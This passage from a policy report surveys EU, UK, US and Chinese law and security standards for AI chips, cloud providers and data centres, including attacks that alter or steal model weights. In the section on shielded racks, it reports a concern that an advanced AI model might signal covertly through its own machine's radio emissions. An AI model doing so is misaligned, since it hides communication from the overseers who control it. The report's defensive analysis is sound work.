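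But the Act also requires manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and without known exploitable flaws. A card sold in 2028 with ECC off would reach customers years after researchers had shown how to exploit that setting. According to Schutzwerk, the guidance does not accept cost alone as evidence that a manufacturer has dealt with a risk. Schutzwerk adds that manufacturers cannot use a vague disclaimer to pass an unsolved design problem to the customer. In its example, instructions to use a product only on trusted networks do not make up for a missing password check.

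Nvidia would struggle to defend describing the card as a product for one user at a time, because manufacturers must also consider uses they can reasonably foresee, and Nvidia sells software for sharing the A6000 among several virtual machines. It would be better to sell the card with ECC on and let the architect switch it off. This would somewhat lower the card's advertised benchmark results, but the customers who would have to change the setting are those who face the least risk.

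A manufacturer's obligation is probably different for cards sold before anyone knew of the attack. Nvidia could release a driver that switched ECC on automatically, but ECC reduces the available memory, so some customers' models would stop working. A clear warning and a simple way to turn on ECC may be all that a manufacturer can sensibly provide. The warning has to reach whoever runs the card, which on a rented server is usually the cloud provider, because the tenant may be unable to act on it.

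The advice would probably meet the duty for cards already sold, but not for new ones. Even then, the manufacturer would have to keep testing, because ECC cannot reliably handle three or more flipped bits in the same block. The Act does not compensate customers for the lost speed and memory.

### Who can claim compensation

Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act do not compensate people harmed by manufacturers, but the revised Product Liability Directive lets some of those people claim compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Older products stay under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

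Under the directive, only individuals can claim for their own losses. They can seek compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. The directive therefore offers no compensation to a company whose model a rival tenant has stolen, or to a cloud provider whose servers no longer start because an attacker has damaged the controller firmware.

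A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the safety-related cybersecurity requirements that apply to it. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from a lack of security updates that were within its control. The Cyber Resilience Act also notes that a manufacturer may be liable for harm that results from a lack of updates.

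Suppose an attacker had used an unpatched management controller to alter the model behind the app that told the patient with chest pain to stay at home. If he suffered lasting injury as a result, he could claim from the company that marketed the app. He could also claim from the maker of a defective component that caused the harm, if the app's manufacturer had control over including that component. An online service that the app needs to function can count as a component, so a cloud provider that ran the model might be liable. It is less clear that an ordinary rented server or its firmware would count as part of the app. The patient could try to claim directly from the server's manufacturer, arguing that the server was itself a defective product.

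An attacker's involvement would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the claimant. A contractual limit would not reduce it either, so AWS or a chip maker could not use the liability caps in its contracts with business customers against the claimant.

His main difficulty would be proving his claim. The altered weights might have disappeared from memory when the server restarted, and he has no access to the provider's records. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective unless the company can prove otherwise. The court must do the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the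 defect or the link is likely.

A chip maker could still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence would be weak for memory errors like those in GPUHammer, because researchers first described the Rowhammer effect in ordinary computer memory in 2014. It would be stronger for a kind of attack that no one had seen before.

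## Legal duties of cloud and data centre operators

The EU's product rules mostly do not cover cloud providers that design their own servers and only rent out access to them, and these providers' contracts cap what they pay when their security fails. The EU fills part of this gap by regulating operators directly under NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022), its general law on the security of networks and information systems.

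NIS2 is a directive, so it applies to companies through national laws. Governments had until 17 October 2024 to pass them. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 countries that they had not finished doing so, and Linklaters' *EU to revamp cyber legislation* (2026) reported early in 2026 that some still had not.

### Which operators NIS2 covers

NIS2 lists cloud providers and data centre operators among its sectors of "high criticality". It generally covers those with at least 50 employees, or with a turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million. Large companies in these sectors are "essential entities", which regulators can audit at any time. Medium-sized ones are usually "important entities", and regulators act against them only when there are signs of non-compliance.

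Under NIS2, a cloud service gives customers on-demand access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A neocloud that rents out GPUs by the hour fits this description. A company that leases a whole GPU cluster to one AI developer for ten years fits it less well, because the developer does not share the machines and cannot easily rent more or fewer. That company may still count as a data centre operator, because NIS2 also covers businesses that house and power other people's computers. According to the preamble in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, data centre operators are included because data centres are not always part of a cloud service. The preamble excludes data centres that a company runs purely for its own purposes. An AI developer that trains models in its own building therefore has no duties as a data centre operator, even if its model weights are valuable.

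A cloud provider answers mainly to the country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, even if its servers are elsewhere in the EU. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that a planned revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would follow the same approach. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in an EU country where it offers services. If it doesn't, any EU country it serves can take action against it.

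### What operators must do

Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, weighing their cost against the likelihood and severity of incidents. This test resembles Learned Hand's negligence formula, but a regulator can apply it before anyone suffers harm. The measures must cover at least ten areas, including backups, encryption, staff access, vulnerability handling and supplier security.

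*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) adds technical requirements for cloud and data centre companies, among others. If a requirement applies only "where appropriate", an operator that skips it must record its reasons. According to the preamble, operators should monitor their systems for incidents and put security clauses in contracts with direct suppliers. This gives cloud providers a legal reason to demand better terms from chip makers, but it does not reach far down the supply chain. For example, a provider that buys servers from HPE has a contract with HPE, but usually none with AMI, which wrote the management controller's firmware.

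NIS2's definition of security includes the integrity of data being processed, which should cover model weights in a GPU's memory. A provider that didn't enable the memory protections that would block Eclypsium's attack would have to explain why that was proportionate. But NIS2 doesn't name those protections, so a regulator would have to rely on the directive's general terms.

The operator's board must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training, and national law must make it possible to hold board members liable for breaches. If an essential entity ignores an order and then misses a final deadline, the authorities can seek to bar its chief executive temporarily from holding a management role. National law must also set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and customer contracts cannot lower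 that maximum. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is at least €2 billion.

### When an incident becomes reportable

The Commission's regulation says which incidents are serious enough to report.

| Event | Cloud provider | Data centre operator |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outage | Longer than 30 minutes | Any length |
| Reduced service | Longer than an hour, for over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | Longer than an hour |
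| Suspected malicious compromise of data | Any number of users | Any number of users |
| Accidental compromise of data | Over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | No separate rule |
| Compromised physical access to the building | No separate rule | Always |

Both must also report any incident that could kill someone, seriously damage someone's health, expose the operator's own trade secrets, or cost the operator more than €500,000 or 5% of its turnover, whichever is lower.

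If an intruder copied one tenant's model weights without interrupting the service, the theft would probably count as a malicious compromise of data, which the provider would have to report even with only one victim. The rule on trade secrets wouldn't apply, because the secrets belong to the tenant.

Operators report in three stages. They have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, both counted from when the operator is reasonably certain of what has happened, as under the Cyber Resilience Act. The final report is due no later than a month after the fuller notification.

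NIS2 has weaker rules on informing customers. An operator must tell them, "where appropriate", about significant incidents likely to harm the provision of its service. If a thief copied a customer's model weights without slowing the servers, the operator could argue that its service was unharmed and that it need not tell the customer. A separate duty to tell customers how to protect themselves from a serious threat might apply, but that advice is of limited use after the weights have been stolen.

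### The changes proposed in January 2026

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance*, the amendments would stop countries from adding their own technical requirements where the Commission has set common ones. They would also let authorities ask victims of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, whether they paid and how much.

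Two of the changes would reduce supervision. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover would generally become important entities. A neocloud with 300 employees that rents out 5,000 GPUs around the clock at €2.50 an hour has a turnover of about €110 million. It is an essential entity now, but under the proposal regulators would usually wait for signs of non-compliance before examining it. Such a company might hold the weights of a leading model, so its staff numbers and turnover are poor measures of what a thief could take.

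The other change would stop regulators from ordering security audits on matters covered by a new "cyber-posture certificate", though they could still inspect premises and request documents. If companies choose and pay the certifiers, Ross Anderson's warning about vendors shopping for lenient evaluators would apply to this scheme too.

The Commission also wanted the power to designate countries as cybersecurity risks. Operators of critical infrastructure might then have had to stop using suppliers with ties to those countries. Governments dropped the idea in early December and will focus on individual companies instead, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026). The wider package is still under negotiation.

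### Direct oversight of banks' cloud providers

Banks, insurers and other financial companies follow a stricter law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. It generally replaces NIS2's security and reporting rules for them. A bank that rents computing remains fully responsible for its own compliance, and DORA requires certain terms in its contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the bank and its regulators inspect the provider, and must require the provider to report developments that could materially affect the service. A provider that refuses these terms, which other customers have to negotiate, can't properly serve banks.

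DORA also puts the most important technology suppliers under direct supervision. The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. The 19 companies on it include the European businesses of AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud, and the data centre landlord Equinix. The list does not include Nvidia or any neocloud.

One of the three authorities leads the supervision of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, and the supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain its refusal. A supplier that withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months.

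The authority cannot impose that penalty on a provider for rejecting a recommendation, but it can publicise the refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service. They would be reluctant to do so, because moving a large bank to another cloud could take years and would disrupt the bank more than the provider.

### The AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The EU's AI Act sets security requirements for AI systems rather than for the computers they run on. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its examples include poisoned training data, tampered components and attacks on confidentiality. Eclypsium's alteration of weights in memory is plainly an attempt to change a system's outputs, and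 under the Act's preamble developers should consider the underlying computing infrastructure where appropriate.

The duty to protect a high-risk AI system from attacks falls on the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a model to score loan applicants therefore has this duty, because such a model is a high-risk system. If the bank runs the model on rented servers, it has to protect the model from attacks through parts of those servers that it cannot see.

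Article 25(4) requires the developer to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in the system. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the developer needs to comply.

The Act does not specify whether computing time or chips count. One argument for including them is that renting out a server is a service. Another is that the Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system list processors and memory as parts of the machine it runs on. However, the preamble's examples of suppliers' contributions concern work such as training, testing and integrating models. A cloud provider could also argue that computing power is like electricity, and that power companies are not expected to sign an agreement, but the comparison is weak because a power company cannot read or change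 the model.

| Supplier | Does it need an agreement with the developer? |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider selling a managed AI platform | Almost certainly |
| Cloud provider renting out GPU servers | Probably |
| Chip maker selling GPUs directly to the developer | Unclear |
| Chip maker selling GPUs to the developer's cloud provider | Probably not, since it does not supply the developer |
| Publisher of free, open-source tools such as Nvidia's Container Toolkit | No, because the Act exempts them |

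Even a supplier that clearly falls under Article 25(4) faces little risk of a penalty for breaching it. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for many breaches, but not for breaches of Article 25. National penalties may cover them instead. A large cloud provider could also offer every customer the same minimal agreement, and a bank that found it inadequate would have few alternatives.

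Neither duty yet applies to the bank's model. An amendment to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains both articles. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Systems already in use on the relevant date are generally exempt from the rules until someone significantly changes their design, so a bank could run an older model for years without either duty applying.

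Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. When they rent machines, they can meet this duty only if the cloud provider cooperates.

### An intrusion that affects a bank's credit model

Suppose a German bank runs its credit-scoring model in a Frankfurt data centre belonging to a cloud provider based in Belgium. An intruder exploits a flaw in a management controller, changes the model's weights and copies loan applications. At 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027 the provider becomes reasonably certain of the intrusion and shuts down its Frankfurt service for three hours. It tells the bank at 11:00. At 13:00 the bank classifies the incident as "major" under DORA.

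Because the loan applications contain personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also applies.

| Who must report | To whom | Law | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Belgian cybersecurity authority | NIS2 | Tuesday 09:00, then Thursday 09:00, then a final report within a month |
| Cloud provider | The bank | GDPR | Without undue delay |
| Cloud provider | Other customers whose service suffers | NIS2 | Without undue delay, where appropriate |
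| Bank | BaFin, the German financial regulator | DORA | Monday 17:00 (four hours after classification), then within 72 hours of the first report, then within a month of the second |
| Bank | Data protection authority | GDPR | Thursday 11:00 |
| Bank | Loan applicants | GDPR | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| Bank | Clients whose financial interests are affected | DORA | Without undue delay |
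| The controller's manufacturer | National response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act | First warning 24 hours after it learns of the exploitation |

The provider and the manufacturer could each send the authorities three reports and the bank could send four, making ten reports with much of the same content. The bank cannot examine the controller, so it would have to copy the provider's explanation of what caused the incident. However, the authorities can't fine a company under NIS2 for conduct that has already led to a GDPR fine.

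In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single online entry point for incident reports. According to Conventus Law, it would take reports under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR, among other laws. The GDPR deadline would become 96 hours, and only high-risk breaches would need reporting. A report of a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act could also satisfy NIS2 if it contained the right information. That would help a company that is both manufacturer and operator, but in the Frankfurt case the manufacturer and operator are different companies. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry group DIGITALEUROPE says it wants the entry point to cover the AI Act as well.

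Several governments objected to having ENISA run the system. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that they thought it too complex and a possible risk to national security. The security concern is reasonable, because a database of recent break-ins across Europe would attract spies. More than a dozen countries backed a compromise that gave ENISA a smaller role, and a Council of the EU paper on the draft refers to national entry points instead. On 21 October, the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that governments had agreed their position. A shared form would save the bank some work, but the bank, the provider and the manufacturer would still each have to report.

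The more serious problem is that probably none of these laws would require the bank to tell applicants that a tampered model had judged them, even if it had wrongly rejected 200 of them before the provider noticed. The bank might have to tell them that someone had copied their data. DORA's notice goes to clients, and rejected applicants may never have become clients. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules cover the model, the bank would have to report a serious incident within 15 days, for example if the altered model had unlawfully discriminated against a group, but that report would go to a regulator, probably BaFin again.

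The provider also has no clear statutory duty to tell the bank about the altered weights. Its GDPR duty concerns personal data, and weights are ordinarily not personal data. The bank can rely on the contract terms that DORA requires, but a start-up with a model on the same servers would have only the provider's standard agreement.

An ordinary outage would have led to fewer reports. If a cooling failure had stopped the service for three hours, the provider would still have had to report it under NIS2, because the outage lasted more than 30 minutes. The bank would have had to report it under DORA only if it affected a critical service and passed at least two of the law's thresholds, such as two hours of downtime and a cost above €100,000. The manufacturer would not have had to report anything.

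### The same intrusion in Britain, America and China

UK regulations from 2018 already require cloud providers to report substantial incidents to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours, but they do not cover data centres as such. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add them. As introduced in November 2025, it applied to data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, which is about 100 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Unlike NIS2, it also covered data centres that companies run only for themselves, from 10 megawatts upwards, which could include an AI developer's own data centre.

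Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says the Bill would also regulate "critical suppliers" that the authorities designate. These could in principle include a cloud provider's hardware vendor. Operators would have to report an incident within 24 hours and again within 72 hours. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), they would then have to identify and inform customers whom the incident had probably harmed. For a tenant whose model weights have been copied, this wording is better than NIS2's because it covers harm to the customer as well as to the service.

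The Bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The House of Lords was due to consider the latest amendments on 7 December. The duties will start only after ministers make further regulations, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. In October, the government also proposed an amendment on learning from AI security incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that this amendment will also need further regulations.

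The United States has no general federal law that requires cloud providers to be secure, and relies heavily on its power as a customer instead. A cloud service that handles federal agencies' data normally needs authorisation under the FedRAMP programme. On the traditional route, an independent assessor checks a service of moderate sensitivity against 323 security controls, and the provider must keep showing that they work. A neocloud with only private customers does not need this authorisation.

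A company's promises about security can lead to FTC action, as GoDaddy's did. Companies that sell to the government can also be liable under the False Claims Act. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws while claiming to meet cybersecurity standards. The government did not have to show that anyone had broken into the machines. A server maker that sells to federal agencies faces the same risk.

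An American bank must tell its regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. Its service provider must tell the bank as soon as possible about an incident that disrupts or degrades services, or is likely to, for four hours or more. The three-hour shutdown would be too short to trigger this duty, and it is debatable whether a secretly altered model counts as a degraded service. A 2022 law will require companies in critical sectors to report major incidents within 72 hours once CISA issues the final rule, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so.

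China's Cybersecurity Law imposes general duties on "network operators", a term that covers almost anyone who runs a network or provides services over one. They must protect their systems according to a government grading scheme, keep network logs for at least six months and plan for emergencies. Under separate rules in force since November 2025, most operators must report larger incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure, which could include a large bank, must do so within one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than Europe's, and an operator could easily have to report an incident before it knows what happened.

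Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan, or about €1.2 million. This is much lower than NIS2's maximum fines, although Chinese authorities can also suspend a business or revoke its licence. The amendments also added an article on AI, which provides for state support for computing infrastructure and closer monitoring of AI risks but sets no specific new duties for operators. Foreign companies generally cannot run a public cloud in mainland China themselves. A Chinese company, Sinnet, operates AWS's Beijing region, so if the intrusion happened there, Sinnet would have to report it.

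## Security standards for AI data centres

NIS2 and the EU's AI Act leave operators to work out what "appropriate" security means when they build a data centre or buy chips. That depends on which attackers they have to keep out. Several recent standards describe those attackers with a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 people for it, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The scale has five levels, and a system reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers listed for that level.

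| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
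| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget at SL5 is 1,000 times that at SL3, and the attacker also has access that a state has built up over decades. A company can get a long way towards SL3 by limiting who and what can read its weights, for example by making staff use interfaces that return a model's answers but don't let anyone copy the weights. At SL5 it must also assume that a spy agency could have altered a chip at the factory or could pick up radio signals from a server, and it needs its suppliers' help to deal with those threats.

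The security levels are based on expert judgement, not measurement. RAND asked specialists how feasible each type of attack was for each class of attacker, then used rough averages of their scores. The specialists disagreed widely about some attacks, such as reconstructing a model's weights from its answers, which they judged to be anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible.

RAND wrote the scale for AI developers and excluded other parties' duties. The scale does not require a developer to reach any particular level. In a later report that applies the same approach to the secret methods behind AI models, RAND calls its framework "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive".

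### What ordinary standards leave out

Many data centres already follow a general security standard. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, examined the most widely used ones, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls for US government systems. It tested them against a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train leading AI models. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that these standards work well in the settings they were written for, which do not include AI training.

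One gap in ordinary standards is that they concentrate on network traffic entering and leaving the building. In a training cluster, huge volumes of data also flow between the AI chips, over networks that have no points where an operator could inspect the traffic, so an intruder who gets inside meets few further checks. The management controllers make this worse, because someone who takes over the management network may be able to reach the whole cluster.

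Another gap is the protection of checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model saved regularly during a long training run so that training can restart after a failure. A thief could steal any of these copies. Saving one every hour for 90 days would produce 2,160 copies if nobody deleted any.

FAI also points out that lost computing time complicates the response to a break-in. If a cluster has 100,000 GPUs that cost $2.50 an hour each, stopping it for a three-day investigation would waste $18 million. The owner therefore has a strong reason to keep training and hope the break-in does no serious harm.

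In the near term, FAI recommends starting from the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and writing an overlay, which adapts a general catalogue of controls to a particular setting. It also advises operators to vet their firmware providers and treat the management network as one of their most sensitive systems. Vetting helps most when buyers can choose another supplier, but FAI notes that they have little leverage because so few companies make the key AI hardware.

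### NIST's draft

NIST reached a similar view of existing standards in July 2026. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, the first public draft of NIST's SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that AI data centres lack established standards and guidelines of their own. They compare these data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay. An AI data centre is more exposed because it may answer requests from the public, draw on outside data and divide a single GPU among several tenants.

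Some of the listed threats, such as attacks through management controllers and UEFI firmware, would be familiar to any reader of Eclypsium's work. Others come from the way AI chips work. For example, if a GPU's memory is not cleared properly after a job, the next tenant may be able to read the previous tenant's data.

Silent data corruption can happen without an attacker, when a defective chip gets a calculation wrong and doesn't report an error. Many such chips pass the factory's tests. The mistake could spoil a training run or change a chatbot's answer as quietly as Eclypsium's attack did. Guo and Tomlinson suggest screening hardware, checking results in software and storing data redundantly. The chip maker is the obvious party to do much of the screening because it can improve its factory tests for every customer at once, but the draft doesn't require it to.

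The draft does not list duties by role. It describes a "trust dilemma" among tenants, model owners and data centre operators. Like CoSAI's eight roles, this leaves out chip and server makers. The draft also excludes the building, power and cooling systems, staff and supply chain, which NIST plans to cover in a related project.

That project may be connected to a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST where Tomlinson works. NIST (2026) listed a talk by Tomlinson, "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", in the programme for a workshop on 22 and 23 July. The title suggests something closer to a full standard than SP 800-239, but the programme does not describe what it would require from suppliers. RAND staff presented a standard for SL3 in the same session.

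Comments on SP 800-239 closed on 25 September 2026. NIST normally revises a draft in response to comments before issuing a final version. Even the final version would be voluntary for companies outside government. It is mainly intended as a basis for later guidelines, which could be much more specific about who is responsible for what.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data centre firms, sets out more definite demands for chip makers. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is at version 0.1, a "preliminary draft" dated March 2026. The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 that quotes the NIST controls and adds what SL5 would require, but only for measures that take years to prepare. Later versions are meant to add the rest.

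The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It has in mind a developer whose models do much of its research and are therefore worth more inside the company than as a product.

Under the draft, such a developer would keep its most capable models in "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave is a network inside a single building with no outside connection, where only tested and signed code can run. Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave. The draft sets no figure for this limit, but at 100,000 bits a second, for example, a thief would need about two and a half years to copy one terabyte of model weights over the network. The same connection could carry roughly 2,000 words of text a second, which is enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot.

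The table compares the two drafts. NIST's text does not assign its suggestions to particular companies, so the middle column sorts the suggestions by who could act on them.

| Party | Guo and Tomlinson | Thiergart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Provide a root of trust and confidential computing; screen out defective chips | Let the chip control its own memory; encrypt links between chips; resist tampering from design onwards |
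| Server or rack maker | Protect firmware against tampering | Supply shielded racks; prove where parts come from; pass security terms on to subcontractors |
| Operator | Guard the public gateway, log activity, have a person approve critical actions | Isolate the weights; limit outgoing data; test a sample of chips before accepting them |

### A chip that controls its own memory

The most demanding hardware requirement in the SL5 standard would make the AI chip itself control what can read its memory. Nobody could override it from the host machine, even with full administrator rights. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell this protection depends on a secure area of the server's main processor, which is a weakness if someone can steal the processor's keys, as the TEE.fail researchers did.

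A developer that wanted such a chip would have to go through several steps:

1. It tells the chip designer what it needs while the chip's basic architecture is still open to change. It must do this well before tapeout, the point at which the finished design goes to the factory.
2. It makes memory isolation a required function in the purchase contract and reserves the right to test the chips before accepting them.
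3. When the chips arrive, it tests a sample by trying to read their memory from the host and to load unsigned firmware. It also checks that the chips can prove their identity.
4. In use, the chip receives encrypted data, shuts the host out of the relevant memory and only then decrypts. It encrypts the results before it lets the host back in.

Even without access to memory, the host still controls which operations the chip runs, and an intruder could combine several approved operations in a way that leaks data. Firmware could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, a developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would complicate the developer's software.

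Thiergart and colleagues say only that hardware security features take "years to develop". If a designer began work in December 2026 and needed three years to deliver chips in quantity, the chips would arrive in December 2029, at the end of the task force's target period. The draft lists the timely supply of suitable chips as an open question. Reaching SL5 within the promised six months also depends on someone ordering the chips long before the decision to use them.

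### A rack that blocks radio signals

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, which a skilled attacker can use to work out what it is processing. The SL5 standard therefore requires shielded racks, on top of the shielding in the building's walls, for machines in a Weight Enclave that process the most capable models. Thiergart and colleagues add a less familiar reason for shielding: an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying its own machine's emissions.

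The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, a specification from the US National Security Agency. The reduction in decibels is

A = 10 × log<sub>10</sub>(P<sub>in</sub> / P<sub>out</sub>)

where P<sub>in</sub> is the signal's power without the shield and P<sub>out</sub> its power with the shield in place. At 100 decibels, the shield lets through one ten-billionth of the power.

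Such strong shielding may be warranted because even a slow leak could expose an encryption key. At 1,000 bits a second, a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second to steal, and a thief who had also obtained the encrypted weights could then read them. One terabyte of weights would take about 250 years at that rate, and RAND reports that many experts think nobody could steal a whole model this way.

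The rack maker has to get power, cooling and network cables through the shield without letting signals escape through the same openings. This is much easier to plan with the server maker than to add to a finished data hall. The draft again gives the lead time only as "years". It also does not specify whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, so a company that ordered them now might pay for more than the final version requires.

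### RAND's data centre for running finished models

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a narrower kind of SL5 facility, which would protect trained models while they process queries. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts joined by data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to show that the most critical components behave as specified.

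The published summary doesn't list duties for suppliers, but the design implies some. RAND wants purpose-built components with as few features as possible. Makers of AI servers tend to sell the opposite, and a management controller with many remote functions would be especially hard to include in such a design. A supplier would also have to share precise design information, because a data sheet doesn't contain enough detail to prove much about a component.

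The software in these data centres would be kept at a fixed version, which limits the value of the prompt security updates that the Cyber Resilience Act requires from manufacturers. A chip maker might release a corrected driver within days, but the operator might then spend months verifying it. Isolation would reduce but not remove the danger in the meantime.

RAND argues that companies could build such centres today with proven technology, whereas the SL5 Task Force does not know whether suitable chips will be ready in time. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the task force also wants to protect training and research, which need more flexible software and far more communication between machines. RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency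 response and pilot projects. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is only that work could start today.

### European and Chinese standards

The main European standard on AI security has no role for companies that only make chips or servers. ETSI, one of the EU's official standards bodies, published it in 2025 as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223). It addresses developers, system operators and data custodians, and also defines end-users and affected entities. A cloud provider could count as a system operator if it deploys AI for customers.

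The ETSI standard reaches suppliers through their customers. It requires ("shall") developers and operators to investigate an outside provider before working with it, but only recommends ("should") that they make sure the provider follows the standard and that their cloud contracts support their own compliance. An operator that uses a poorly secured component must justify the choice in writing. ETSI's example of a justification is that no other supplier was available, which will often be true for buyers of AI chips.

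A second ETSI document, *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026), deals much more directly with hardware. It is for designers of the platforms that run AI in data centres. The platform must have secure boot, and its designers must ensure that physical debugging ports no longer work after manufacture. Tenants who share an AI chip must not be able to reach each other's part of it. The document recommends but does not require separating them in hardware, which is harder to bypass than separation in software.

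The specification also recommends that a platform be able to verify a model's integrity before an "inference task". If that means before every answer, the check might catch weights that someone had altered in memory, but a single check at start-up would miss Eclypsium's attack, as Nvidia's file signatures did.

China has a standard on the same subject, GB/T 45958-2025, which is recommended rather than compulsory, as "GB/T" indicates. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing Platforms*, a national committee issued it on 1 August 2025 and it took effect on 1 February 2026. Akin Gump's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) summarises an earlier draft, which gave guidance to the platforms' designers and builders and served as a reference for users. The designers and builders would include at least some hardware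 makers, although the final text may differ from the draft.

CSAC, a Chinese industry association, has also written a standard specifically for AI chips. Its *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025) took effect on 28 May 2026. Standards from such associations are voluntary.

| Text | Status | Can it bind a hardware maker? |
|---|---|---|
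| SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson | Draft, July 2026 | No, it is an analysis with suggestions |
| CAISI's framework, listed by NIST | Presented in July 2026 | Unclear |
| SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues | Preliminary draft, March 2026 | Only if a buyer puts it in a contract |
| EN 304 223, from ETSI | Final, December 2025 | Not directly, only through customers' contracts |
| TS 104 033, from ETSI | Final, May 2026 | Only if a buyer or law adopts it |
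| GB/T 45958-2025, listed by Digital Policy Alert | Final, in force since February 2026 | Only if a buyer or law adopts it |
| T/CSAC 024-2025, from CSAC | Final, in force since May 2026 | Only if a buyer or law adopts it |

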